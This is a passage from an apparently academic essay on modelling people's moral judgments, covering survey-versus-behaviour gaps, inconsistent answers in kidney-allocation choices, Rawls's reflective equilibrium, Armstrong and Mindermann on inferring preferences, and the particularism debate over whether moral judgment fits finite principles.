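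People can also sincerely hold a judgment and fail to live up to it. Someone who keeps £12 while a stranger gets shocks may believe throughout that this is wrong. A model that predicted the person would judge it wrong would be correct, but using that prediction to forecast their conduct would be a mistake.

This explanation fits the experiment with money better than the one with mice. The students gained nothing by shocking the single mouse, and doing nothing was easier, so temptation can't explain why more of them pressed the button than the readers' answers suggested. It seems more likely that seeing the five mice changed what the students thought they should do, or that the readers had misjudged themselves. Neither experiment can settle this, because the readers in both predicted what they would do, and nobody asked the people facing the real choice what they thought was right.

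### What data would a model of conduct need?

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people what is right and what they would do, then ask the same people again what is right when they face the real choice, and observe what they do. If someone says both times that keeping the money is wrong but keeps it anyway, they have acted against a judgment that did not change. If their second answer is different, the real situation has changed their judgment, and a model of judgment would need to include whatever changed it.

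The small number of choices is a harder problem. The kidney surveys collected 60 comparisons in a session, but participants in the shock experiments made one or two sacrificial choices each. That is enough to estimate *a*, and perhaps *b*, for a group, but not one person's weights. An experiment can collect many choices with real stakes by paying out on one chosen at random, as Dickinson did, and a hierarchical model could combine these choices with the person's survey answers.

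Experiments also need to vary the features of the situation. None of these changed who was watching, for example. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked participants whether they had felt watched and found no significant link with the money they kept, but only 15 people answered. Bostyn suspects that a wish to look virtuous affects hypothetical answers more than real behaviour. To test this, researchers would need to have some people choose in private and others in front of an audience, for both hypothetical and real stakes. They would then need to test the fitted model on a new kind of situation, because a correction learned from the mouse experiment would raise the predicted readiness to sacrifice one for five without showing how much money a person would keep.

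## Which answers should the model keep when a person's answers conflict?

When people's actions differ from their survey answers, a researcher can choose which to model. The choice is harder when one person gives conflicting answers to the same question. Suppose patient A would gain 20 years of life from a kidney and has no dependents, while patient B would gain 10 years and has one. On Monday, a participant called Nadia gives the kidney to A. On Friday, she gives it to B, though nothing about the patients has changed. Fitting a model to both answers treats them as equally good evidence of her views, but one of them may be a mistake.

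### Five explanations for two answers

| What may have happened | What the model should do | What Nadia will choose next time |
|---|---|---|
| She misread Friday's question | Discard Friday's answer | Probably A |
| The two patients are nearly tied for her | Record a probability | Either |
| She changed her mind during the week | Update to Friday's answer | Probably B |
| Something irrelevant swayed her, such as which patient was on the left | Correct for it | Depends on which answer it affected |
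| She holds two values that favour different patients | Represent both | Either, and reluctantly |

When a person finds two options nearly equal, their answers can conflict by chance alone. If Nadia has a 0.62 probability of choosing A each time she is asked, her two answers will differ 47 per cent of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38).

Inattention often shows elsewhere in the survey. Keswani and colleagues excluded 183 of their 1,410 participants for failing questions that tested whether they were reading carefully. But it would be a mistake to discard an answer just because it is unusual for that person, since doing so would make anybody look consistent.

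Asking the same question more times helps to distinguish a near-tie from a change of mind. Suppose people who change their minds do so once, at a random point, and answer against their current view one time in ten. Nadia's two answers are then only 1.6 times as probable if she changed her mind as if she chose at random. If she had chosen A four times and then B four times, her answers would be about ten times as probable under a change of mind as under random choice.

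Even a lasting change isn't always an improvement. Many participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features in later sessions. If they were tired, their earlier answers are better evidence of what they think. But people may also work out what matters to them by making choices, in which case their later answers are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the choices alone which of these happened.

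In the data, a conflict of values may look just like a near-tie. One person in the kidney interviews faced the same choice as Nadia and worried that ten years could determine whether the patient left behind a child or a young adult. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. A probability of 0.5 would not distinguish this person from someone who doesn't care. Flanigan and Si argue that forcing a choice makes people seem to endorse a hard answer as fully as an easy one.

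How to treat conflicting answers also depends on the purpose of the model. A researcher who only wants to predict Nadia's next answer should keep her mistakes in the data, because she may be just as tired or distracted next time. Discarding or correcting answers makes more sense if the model is meant to represent her views, for example in a program that allocates kidneys on her behalf.

### Rawls's filter

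John Rawls proposed a way of selecting judgments in 1951, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He was looking for principles that could settle conflicts between people's interests, and he needed judgments to test them against. He began by describing a competent moral judge, who has at least ordinary intelligence and knowledge, looks for reasons on both sides, tries to allow for their own biases, and can imagine what each interest means to the people who have it. A considered judgment is one that meets seven conditions:

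- the judge will not suffer for deciding either way;
- the judge does not stand to gain from the decision;
- the case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult;
- the judge has looked into the facts and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak;
- the judge feels certain;
- competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places;
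- the judge has not reached the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles.

The last condition is there to prevent circularity, because a judgment that someone derived from a principle can't be independent evidence for it.

Nadia's answers fail at least two of these conditions, since her case is hypothetical and she decided it one way on Monday and the other on Friday. Nearly all the data from the car, trolley and kidney surveys would fail too, because those cases are also hypothetical.

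Applying only the stability condition would keep some of the data, but mostly answers to the easy questions. In the larger of the early kidney studies, a researcher who kept only the easy pairs would raise the accuracy ceiling to about 99 per cent, but would learn nothing about how well the model predicts choices that people find hard.

Rawls wanted principles that a competent person could apply to cases people had already judged and reach the same verdicts. The principles had to match people's answers but did not have to explain what caused them. They also had to be simple enough for an ordinary person to use, which would rule out a neural network, however accurate.

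Later versions of the filter are less strict. The encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes one that removes judgments that are unstable over time, that the person has little confidence in, or that were made while distraught. This version doesn't require the case to be real, so some survey answers could pass.

### One round of revision

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which a person's principles and considered judgments fit together. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) notes that philosophers also use it for the method of reaching that state. The person filters their initial judgments and proposes principles to explain the ones that remain. If a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person may revise either one, and repeats this until the principles and judgments agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's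 *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the judgments can be general as well as particular.

Suppose Nadia is confident of three judgments:

1. If two patients differ only in how many years they would gain, the one who would gain more should get the kidney.
2. If they differ only in that one has a dependent, that patient should get it.
3. A hospital should not rank patients by how useful they are to other people.

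Nadia proposes that the kidney should go wherever it does the most good for everyone affected. This explains her first two judgments but conflicts with the third, because it would put a surgeon ahead of a cleaner who would gain slightly more years. She is surer that putting the surgeon first is wrong than she is of her principle, so she changes the principle.

She then asks herself why dependents mattered to her, and realises she had been thinking of a young child with nobody else to look after it. Her new principle is to decide by life-years unless a young child would lose its only carer. She also revises her judgments, giving up judgment 2 for patients whose dependents have another carer and accepting one exception to judgment 3.

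The new principle favours patient A unless B's dependent is a young child with no other carer. Nadia couldn't tell from the survey whether this was the case, so she may have pictured a teenager with two parents on Monday and a toddler with one on Friday. If so, neither answer was a mistake, and the model needs another feature.

Real people may not reach such a tidy result. Even if Nadia does, she may go back to her old habits when she answers quickly next week. A model fitted to her revised judgments could then represent her views better than one fitted to her old answers, but predict her next answer less well.

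### Whose filter, and which starting point?

Whoever writes the filter decides which judgments count. Even a rule that seems neutral, such as excluding judgments people make while upset, can exclude useful ones, because a nurse who has just watched a patient die may notice something a calm person would miss. Rawls replied that he had chosen characteristics that help people find things out and did not define competence by race, class or the conclusions a judge reaches.

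This is a good answer to the charge that he picked people who agreed with him. It is less convincing as a defence of the requirement that a judge give every interest the same care as their own. Someone who believes we may put our families first could reasonably object that this requirement already favours impartiality.

Some philosophers would exclude fewer judgments. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight described considered judgments as those people make in idealised circumstances and without errors. Knight later doubted that we should exclude judgments containing errors, and rejected the requirement of confidence because hesitant judgments may capture something we consider important on reflection. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that there is no need to preselect judgments at all.

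This approach has the advantage that people can still drop a careless judgment once they see what it conflicts with. But they may keep a common prejudice because it fits with their other prejudices. A modeller who is unsure about a filter can fit the model with and without it. If the weights hardly change, the filter makes little practical difference to that model.

Another objection is that people who start with different views may end with different views. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that the method may only rearrange the prejudices people began with. Someone certain that the rich deserve better medical care could find principles that fit that view and reach a stable equilibrium.

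Defenders such as Norman Daniels recommend a "wide" reflective equilibrium, which also includes background theories. The person in the example might then discover that their view depends on a false belief about why people are poor. This gives people more chances to notice a bad starting point, but it does not guarantee that they will agree.

A descriptive model can represent people who settle on different principles by giving each person different weights. A bigger problem would arise if the same person could settle on several different sets of principles. The boxcar experiments make this seem quite likely, since seeing the push first changed how people rated the switch. If Nadia had thought about the toddler before the surgeon, she might have kept her first principle and given up judgment 3. The model would then have no single set of considered judgments to match. Researchers could test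 this by giving people the same cases in different orders and comparing the principles they settle on.

### Can behaviour show which answers are mistakes?

A modeller can correct a mistake only after identifying it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never show which actions are mistakes, even to an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. They describe a person by a reward function, R, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and many combinations of p and R produce the same π.

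Two descriptions of Nadia are enough to show the problem:

- She wants patients to live long and children to have carers, and she usually picks the patient she values more.
- She wants the opposite, and she usually picks the patient she values less.

Both predict exactly the same choices. In symbols, define a reversed planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Other descriptions fit Nadia's choices too. She may value nothing and choose out of habit. Or she may value exactly what she does, including choosing A on Mondays and B on Fridays, and so have never made a mistake.

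Collecting more choices would not help, because these descriptions all predict the same choices. Scientists often choose the simplest of such explanations, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the values and the planner. Reversing Nadia's values and her planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed description is almost as short as the original.

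The description of Nadia as a creature of habit is probably shorter than either of the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that a program needs 1,000 lines to reproduce her behaviour. Every description has to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than this, and the habit description is hardly longer. A sensible account of Nadia also has to specify how strongly each bias affects her in each situation, so it might take 1,300 lines. Occam's razor would therefore favour the habit description.

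Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the habit description is close to the shortest possible, and that the reversed description is about as long as the sensible one. Both proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They only conjecture that the sensible description is longer than the habit one. They argue, for example, that biases are intricate, since irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the result about the reversed description doesn't depend on it.

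This does no harm to a model that only predicts choices, because all the descriptions give the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where choosing between two theories with identical predictions makes no practical difference. With preferences, the choice of description matters once somebody acts on them. A program that allocated kidneys on Nadia's behalf would give them to the opposite patients if it used the reversed description.

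### Assumptions that narrow the options

People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which do not come from observation. Assuming that people usually pick the option they prefer is enough to rule out the reversed Nadia.

Other assumptions specify which influences count as biases. Almost no one thinks a patient's position on a screen should affect who gets a kidney. If Nadia chose patient A 80 per cent of the time when A was on the left and 60 per cent when A was on the right, a modeller could reasonably correct for position by using the average, 70 per cent.

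People often disagree about what counts as a mistake. If Nadia favours patients from her own town, the modeller may call it a bias while she calls it loyalty. If she approves of a policy when the question uses the word "saved" but not when it uses "die", the wording has clearly affected her, but that doesn't show which answer is closer to her real view.

A model that assumes all mistakes are random will treat any mistake a person keeps repeating as a preference. Some researchers have instead modelled specific biases, such as overvaluing the near future, and estimated them together with the person's preferences. This can work, but only for biases the researchers thought to include.

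How a person reaches a decision can also be evidence of what they want, as a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann suggests. Alice calls Bob's bet with a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. She may want to win money and trust the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. The call fits both aims, even though they are opposites. If we could observe her thinking and saw that she had worked out the odds from the cards and ignored Bob's manner, wanting money would be the better explanation.

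### Remedies, tested and untested

Asking people for their reasons is the nearest practical substitute for observing their thinking directly. It might reveal that Nadia had imagined two different children. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions to rank the features and describe their strategy, but did not test whether such accounts can settle which of two conflicting answers to keep. People often don't know what influenced them, so Nadia might invent a reason afterwards. Researchers could check whether the reason she gives predicts her choices between new patients.

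Researchers could also show people their conflicting answers and let them decide which one they stand by. Keswani and colleagues suggest this but did not try it. In a related 1974 study described by Armstrong and Mindermann, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some participants changed their minds about what was rational. They may have understood the problem better or just given in to the experimenter. It would be safer to show Nadia both answers without arguing for either. Even then, reconsidering may not remove a bias, since telling people to reflect did not reduce order effects in the boxcar experiment.

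Giving later answers more weight helps if people have changed their minds for good. Suppose Nadia chose A in four sessions and B in the fifth. If each session counts twice as much as the one before, A's share of her answers falls from 80 to 48 per cent, which would be a serious error if she was just tired in the last session. Methods of this kind exist, but Keswani and colleagues did not test them on their kidney data. They did find that models of the least stable participants usually became less accurate over later sessions. This suggests that recent answers would predict these people's next choices better, though it doesn't show that those answers were better judgments.

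A researcher who models noise can keep every answer but limit the influence of any one. Suppose a model gives Nadia a 2 per cent probability of preferring B. If the researcher assumes that one answer in ten records the wrong patient, the probability that her recorded answer is B rises to 11.6 per cent (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98). An answer of B is less surprising under this assumption and changes the estimated weights less.

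This remedy has been tested the most, although much of the testing used simulated people. In one of Flanigan and Si's simulations, the program had to learn the shape of the noise instead of assuming the logistic rule. This made almost no difference when respondents could report indecision, but slowed learning when they could not. A noise model can also treat a real change of mind as a series of slips, and then go on predicting the old view for too long.

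Each remedy suits only some of the explanations for Nadia's answers, so a researcher has to find out why they conflict before choosing a remedy. Researchers could show participants the same pair of patients repeatedly until some contradicted themselves, then ask those participants for their reasons and which answer they stood by. They could fit one model with each remedy and test all the models a month later, both on what the participants chose and on what they endorsed after seeing their earlier answers. The model that best predicts their choices may not best match the answers they endorse.

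## Could any finite set of principles capture moral judgment?

Suppose Nadia looks over her conflicting answers and settles on one verdict for each of 100 pairs of patients. A modeller can now fit her judgments without worrying about contradictions, but it may still be impossible to write them down as principles. Philosophers known as generalists think that moral judgment depends on principles, and particularists deny this. They mostly argue about what makes acts right, but their dispute also matters for modelling, because people who respond to moral reasons will judge in ways that reflect how those reasons work.

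The question runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Some function fits Nadia's judgments, meaning that it returns her verdict on every case she has judged.
- A set of principles short enough for a person to read and understand fits them.
- Such a set also gives her verdict on cases she hasn't judged yet.

### Why a perfect fit can be worthless

Every finite list of judgments has a function that fits it, provided no case on the list has two different verdicts. A lookup table of Nadia's 100 verdicts is one such function, and it is 100 per cent accurate on those cases. It would be just as accurate if she had decided each pair by coin toss and kept to the result.

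The table has no entry for the next pair, and there are far too many ways to extend it. If ten yes-or-no features describe a case, there are 1,024 possible cases. After Nadia judges 100 of them, 924 remain, so 2⁹²⁴ different functions (a number with 279 digits) agree with her judgments so far.

A similar function exists for moral truth if, as most philosophers accept, two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that particularists and generalists alike generally refuse to call this function a principle, because it would be a gigantic list of alternatives, full of irrelevant facts, that explained nothing.

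*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) uses games to show that some lists of alternatives are more useful than others. If there were only four games in the world, they would all have the property of being one of those four, which is true but uninteresting. It would be more interesting if every game were competitive, tested a skill or depended on luck, because that claim could be false and could help someone recognise a fifth game.

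Even a short rule that fits every past case may fail on the next one. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) discusses Wittgenstein's example of a man who is told to keep adding 2, does so up to 1000, and then writes 1004 and 1008. Both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that" fit his first 500 numbers, so an observer can't tell which rule predicts him better until he writes the next one.

### McDowell on moral outlooks without a code

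McDowell starts with the example of a kind person, who pays attention to other people's feelings. Sometimes, though, the important fact is that someone has a right to something, even if respecting that right will upset someone else. To act well, a kind person therefore also has to recognise what fairness requires, and the same goes for the other virtues. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single sensitivity to what a situation demands.

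McDowell doubts that rules could express this sensitivity. Following Aristotle, he thinks that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However carefully people write out their moral views as rules, they will meet cases where applying the rules mechanically seems wrong to them, and not necessarily because they have changed their minds. He says this of "any reasonably adult moral outlook", so he includes ordinary people as well as exceptionally good ones.

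In one of McDowell's examples, a person misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Concern for the friend explains the act, but the person has other concerns that might matter more on another evening. McDowell thinks nobody could draw up a ranking of concerns in advance that would settle every such choice. Instead, the person sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters in this situation. The other considerations may not even count as reasons. McDowell thinks that when courage requires someone to stay, a brave person sees the danger as no reason to leave, rather than as a reason that is outweighed. To capture this, a weighted sum would have to give danger zero weight in some situations but not in others.

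Many people feel that judgments can't really be consistent unless they follow a rule. McDowell replies that even the rule "add 2" doesn't guarantee consistency. We only ever see a person apply the rule finitely many times, and what they have written up to 1000 is always compatible with their writing 1004 next. We are confident that people will write 1002 because we share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If arithmetic relies on that shared sense, then moral judgment is not undermined by relying on it more openly.

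This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that moral judgment has no code. "Add 2" is a short and very accurate model of what people do when asked to add 2. The case against a code depends on the claim that exceptions will keep turning up, which is partly a prediction about what people will judge. McDowell also accepts that a physiological mechanism could support a scientific prediction of how somebody will continue a series. He objects only to treating such a mechanism as what the person understands.

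### Dancy on reasons that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has a more specific objection to principles. He rejects an assumption that Peter Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, explains with a case of adultery. The case may involve deceit, promise-breaking, pleasure and love, and we may not know how to judge it overall, but we think we know which way each of these counts.

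Dancy holds that the same feature can count differently in different cases, a view he calls the holism of reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Nate Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) takes a moral example from Dancy. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if the book turns out to be stolen.

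In another of Dancy's examples, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but can count in favour when the act is a protest against a law that interferes with private life. Suppose a survey asks somebody about equal numbers of four kinds of act, and the person approves of them at these rates (the numbers are made up):

| | Legal | Illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary act | 50% | 27% |
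| Protest | 50% | 73% |

A logistic model with one weight for illegality and one for protest can't reproduce this table. The person approves of half of the illegal acts and half of the legal ones, so the fitted weight on illegality is zero. The model predicts 38 per cent approval for every ordinary act and 62 per cent for every protest, which is off by 11 or 12 percentage points for all four kinds of act. The weights would suggest that this person doesn't care about the law. If protests were rare in the survey, the weight on illegality would be negative. The model would then predict most answers well, but it would wrongly predict that illegality makes this person less likely to approve of a protest.

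### Exceptions that follow rules

One more term repairs the model:

score = −1 × illegal + 2 × illegal × protest

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. An ordinary illegal act scores −1, an illegal protest scores +1 and every legal act scores 0. The logistic rule turns these scores into exactly the percentages in the table. Illegality still lowers the score of an ordinary act and raises the score of a protest, but by a fixed rule.

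Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make essentially this reply to Dancy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that principles can specify when a consideration counts. "Return what you borrowed unless it was stolen" is still a principle. Kant arguably held a view of this kind, since he thought a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law.

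Dancy answers that if reasons vary in this way, any principles that fit them would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge respond that whether the fit is accidental depends on what goodness and rightness are, not on whether reasons vary. The question matters less to a modeller, because an accidental regularity predicts as well as any other while it lasts.

McKeever and Ridge also argue that a wise person could not judge reliably in new situations unless morality had a pattern to learn. That pattern would have to consist of a finite number of considerations and a finite number of conditions that determine, in regular ways, whether each one counts. Critics reply that this exaggerates how reliable wise people are, since even their skill may fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances.

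The number of exceptions a set of principles needs makes a big practical difference. With 20 yes-or-no features, a model needs 20 weights if the features simply add up, and another 190 if each pair can interact, for a total of 210 that a patient person could read. If every combination of features can matter in its own way, the model needs 1,048,576 numbers, one for each possible case, which is too many to read and amounts to a lookup table again.

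Richard Holton argues that principles explain every moral truth, but that no finite set of principles explains every one. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one given the facts. The extra clause protects the principle from counterexamples but makes it hard to use in a model, because the modeller has to know every principle that might override it.

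Selim Berker argues against particularists that if no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict, it becomes unclear what it means for a reason to count in favour of an act. In a weighted sum, it means that the reason raises the act's score. A particularist who rejects all such formulas needs another explanation.

### Ross's duties

W. D. Ross took a position between the two camps in 1930. He listed several "prima facie duties", such as gratitude and keeping promises, which always count in favour of an act but can be outweighed by another duty. If you have promised to meet someone for lunch and pass a car accident on the way, the promise still counts, but helping the victim matters more. Ross gave no general ranking of the duties. Written as a weighted sum, his account fixes the sign of each weight but leaves its size to judgment in each case.

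*Jonathan Dancy's Particularism* (Paya, 2008) quotes Dancy's description of a progression from one moral principle, to many, to none. Ross held the middle position. Hooker is a critic of particularism, but in *Moral Particularism* (1999) he lists among its attractions that no attempt to codify morality as a strictly ranked list of rules has been plausible. This helps explain why someone might stop at Ross's position or go on to particularism.

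Without a ranking, Ross's list predicts very little, because it settles a choice only when all the relevant duties favour the same option. If six duties bear on a choice between two options, and each is independently equally likely to favour either one, they all agree only about 3 per cent of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). A modeller could weight the duties equally, and Dawes showed that equal weights often predict well, but Ross never claimed that his duties were equally important.

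A defender of Ross could also answer Dancy's example by choosing more basic features. Perhaps illegality can count for or against an act, but "breaks a fair law" always counts against it and "resists unjust interference" always counts for it. A model with fixed weights might then work. But whoever prepares the data would have to decide whether each law is fair, so the model would rely on the kind of moral judgment it was supposed to predict.

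### Could people learn moral words without a pattern?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a pattern in the acts people call right or wrong. They describe a verdict that reverses twice. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that it saved a life and judge it right. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result and judge it wrong again. These reversals don't rule out a short principle, since "breaking a promise is wrong unless it saves more lives than it costs" fits all three verdicts.

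Tsu sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument, which is about learning. People meet only a finite number of examples of wrong acts, yet they can go on to apply the word "wrong" to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that wrong acts share a feature that learners pick up on, even if that feature is a complicated list of alternatives.

Tsu reports Jay Garfield's reply that a pattern would have to be short and clear for minds like ours to learn it. If so, it is odd that nobody has managed to state it convincingly, even for a word like "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people may learn patterns they can't state, as children do with grammar. Tsu thinks they still need to explain how this happens.

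McDowell thinks a hidden formula would make moral learning harder to explain. A pupil sees a few examples, hears some discussion of why each act was the thing to do, and then copes with new cases. If this required a formula, the pupil would have to guess it from very little evidence. McDowell finds it easier to believe that the teaching refines the pupil's sense of which situations are alike. Dancy's *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) also accepts that we may learn from examples, but denies that only a generalist can explain the similarities between them.

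Suppose a child judges each new act by finding the most similar act that an adult has already praised or condemned. This procedure is finite and works on new cases, but it contains no principle about taking toys or telling lies. The argument from learning is therefore good evidence that something systematic connects old cases with new ones, but much weaker evidence that anyone could state that connection as a short set of principles, as Mikhail tried to do with his rules about battery and side effects.

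### Guarini's network

Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people could classify situations without principles. Guarini (2006) tested this idea with a simple network in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*. Such a network learns from cases that already have verdicts. Whenever it gives a wrong verdict, the computer slightly adjusts the network's numbers, and nobody has to enter a rule such as "killing is wrong except in self-defence".

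Guarini's simulations suggested that a network might manage non-trivial classification this way, but that reclassification was more of a problem. People also revise their verdicts after comparing cases. To revise her view about dependents, Nadia had to find the relevant difference between cases and decide which judgment to give up. A network that only turns descriptions into verdicts does neither. Retraining it on a corrected verdict would change its output, but someone would first have to choose the correction.

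The simulations also couldn't show that people classify cases as the network does, or that the trained network contained no principles. A network trained on the answers of someone who always saves the larger group will probably learn to compare the sizes of the groups, although nobody programmed that rule into it.

In a later paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini is more doubtful that networks help Dancy. The paper relies on the idea of a "surveyable" standard, one of limited length and complexity. Guarini treats such standards as attempts to state how cases resemble each other. On this view, "killing counts against an act" could describe part of how a network sorts its cases, even if the rest is too complicated to state.

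### Does an unreadable model favour either side?

A trained network is a finite set of instructions. If one predicted a person's judgments of new cases well, it would refute the view that no finite procedure could. But McDowell and Dancy can accept such a network, since neither would call its thousands of numbers principles. It also wouldn't give much support to generalists who want principles that people could understand and give as reasons.

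A failure to find a readable rule in a network is also hard to interpret, because there may be no such rule or researchers may not have looked hard enough. For the car dilemmas, researchers eventually found a weighted sum that matched the network's accuracy. This is some evidence for codification, although the formula had over 200 terms. The dilemmas also came from a fixed list of characters and situations, while particularists expect principles to fail because of features that nobody thought to list.

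Language models can handle features of a case that nobody listed. Their success with the newly written stories in the study by Dillion, Liu and colleagues suggests that average judgments follow a pattern that extends to new cases. It doesn't show whether one person's judgments are equally learnable, or whether a short set of principles would have predicted the averages just as well.

In a more direct test, researchers would write the best principles they could find for a person's first 500 judgments, try them on unfamiliar kinds of situation, add whatever exceptions they needed, and repeat the process with new situations. Generalists should expect the exceptions to become rarer, while particularists should expect each batch to need about as many as the last. Researchers could also compare the principles with a network trained on the same answers. If the principles were right 75 per cent of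 the time and the network 76 per cent, there would be little sign of a pattern that the principles had missed. If the network reached 90 per cent, the principles would be missing a great deal, whether or not anyone could put it into words.

The researchers would also have to allow for ordinary inconsistency. Someone who followed a single principle but answered against it one time in ten would produce about 50 apparent exceptions in 500 judgments, and more at the same rate if the researchers added cases. Asking about those 50 cases again would help, because the person would usually correct a slip but give the same answer to a real exception.
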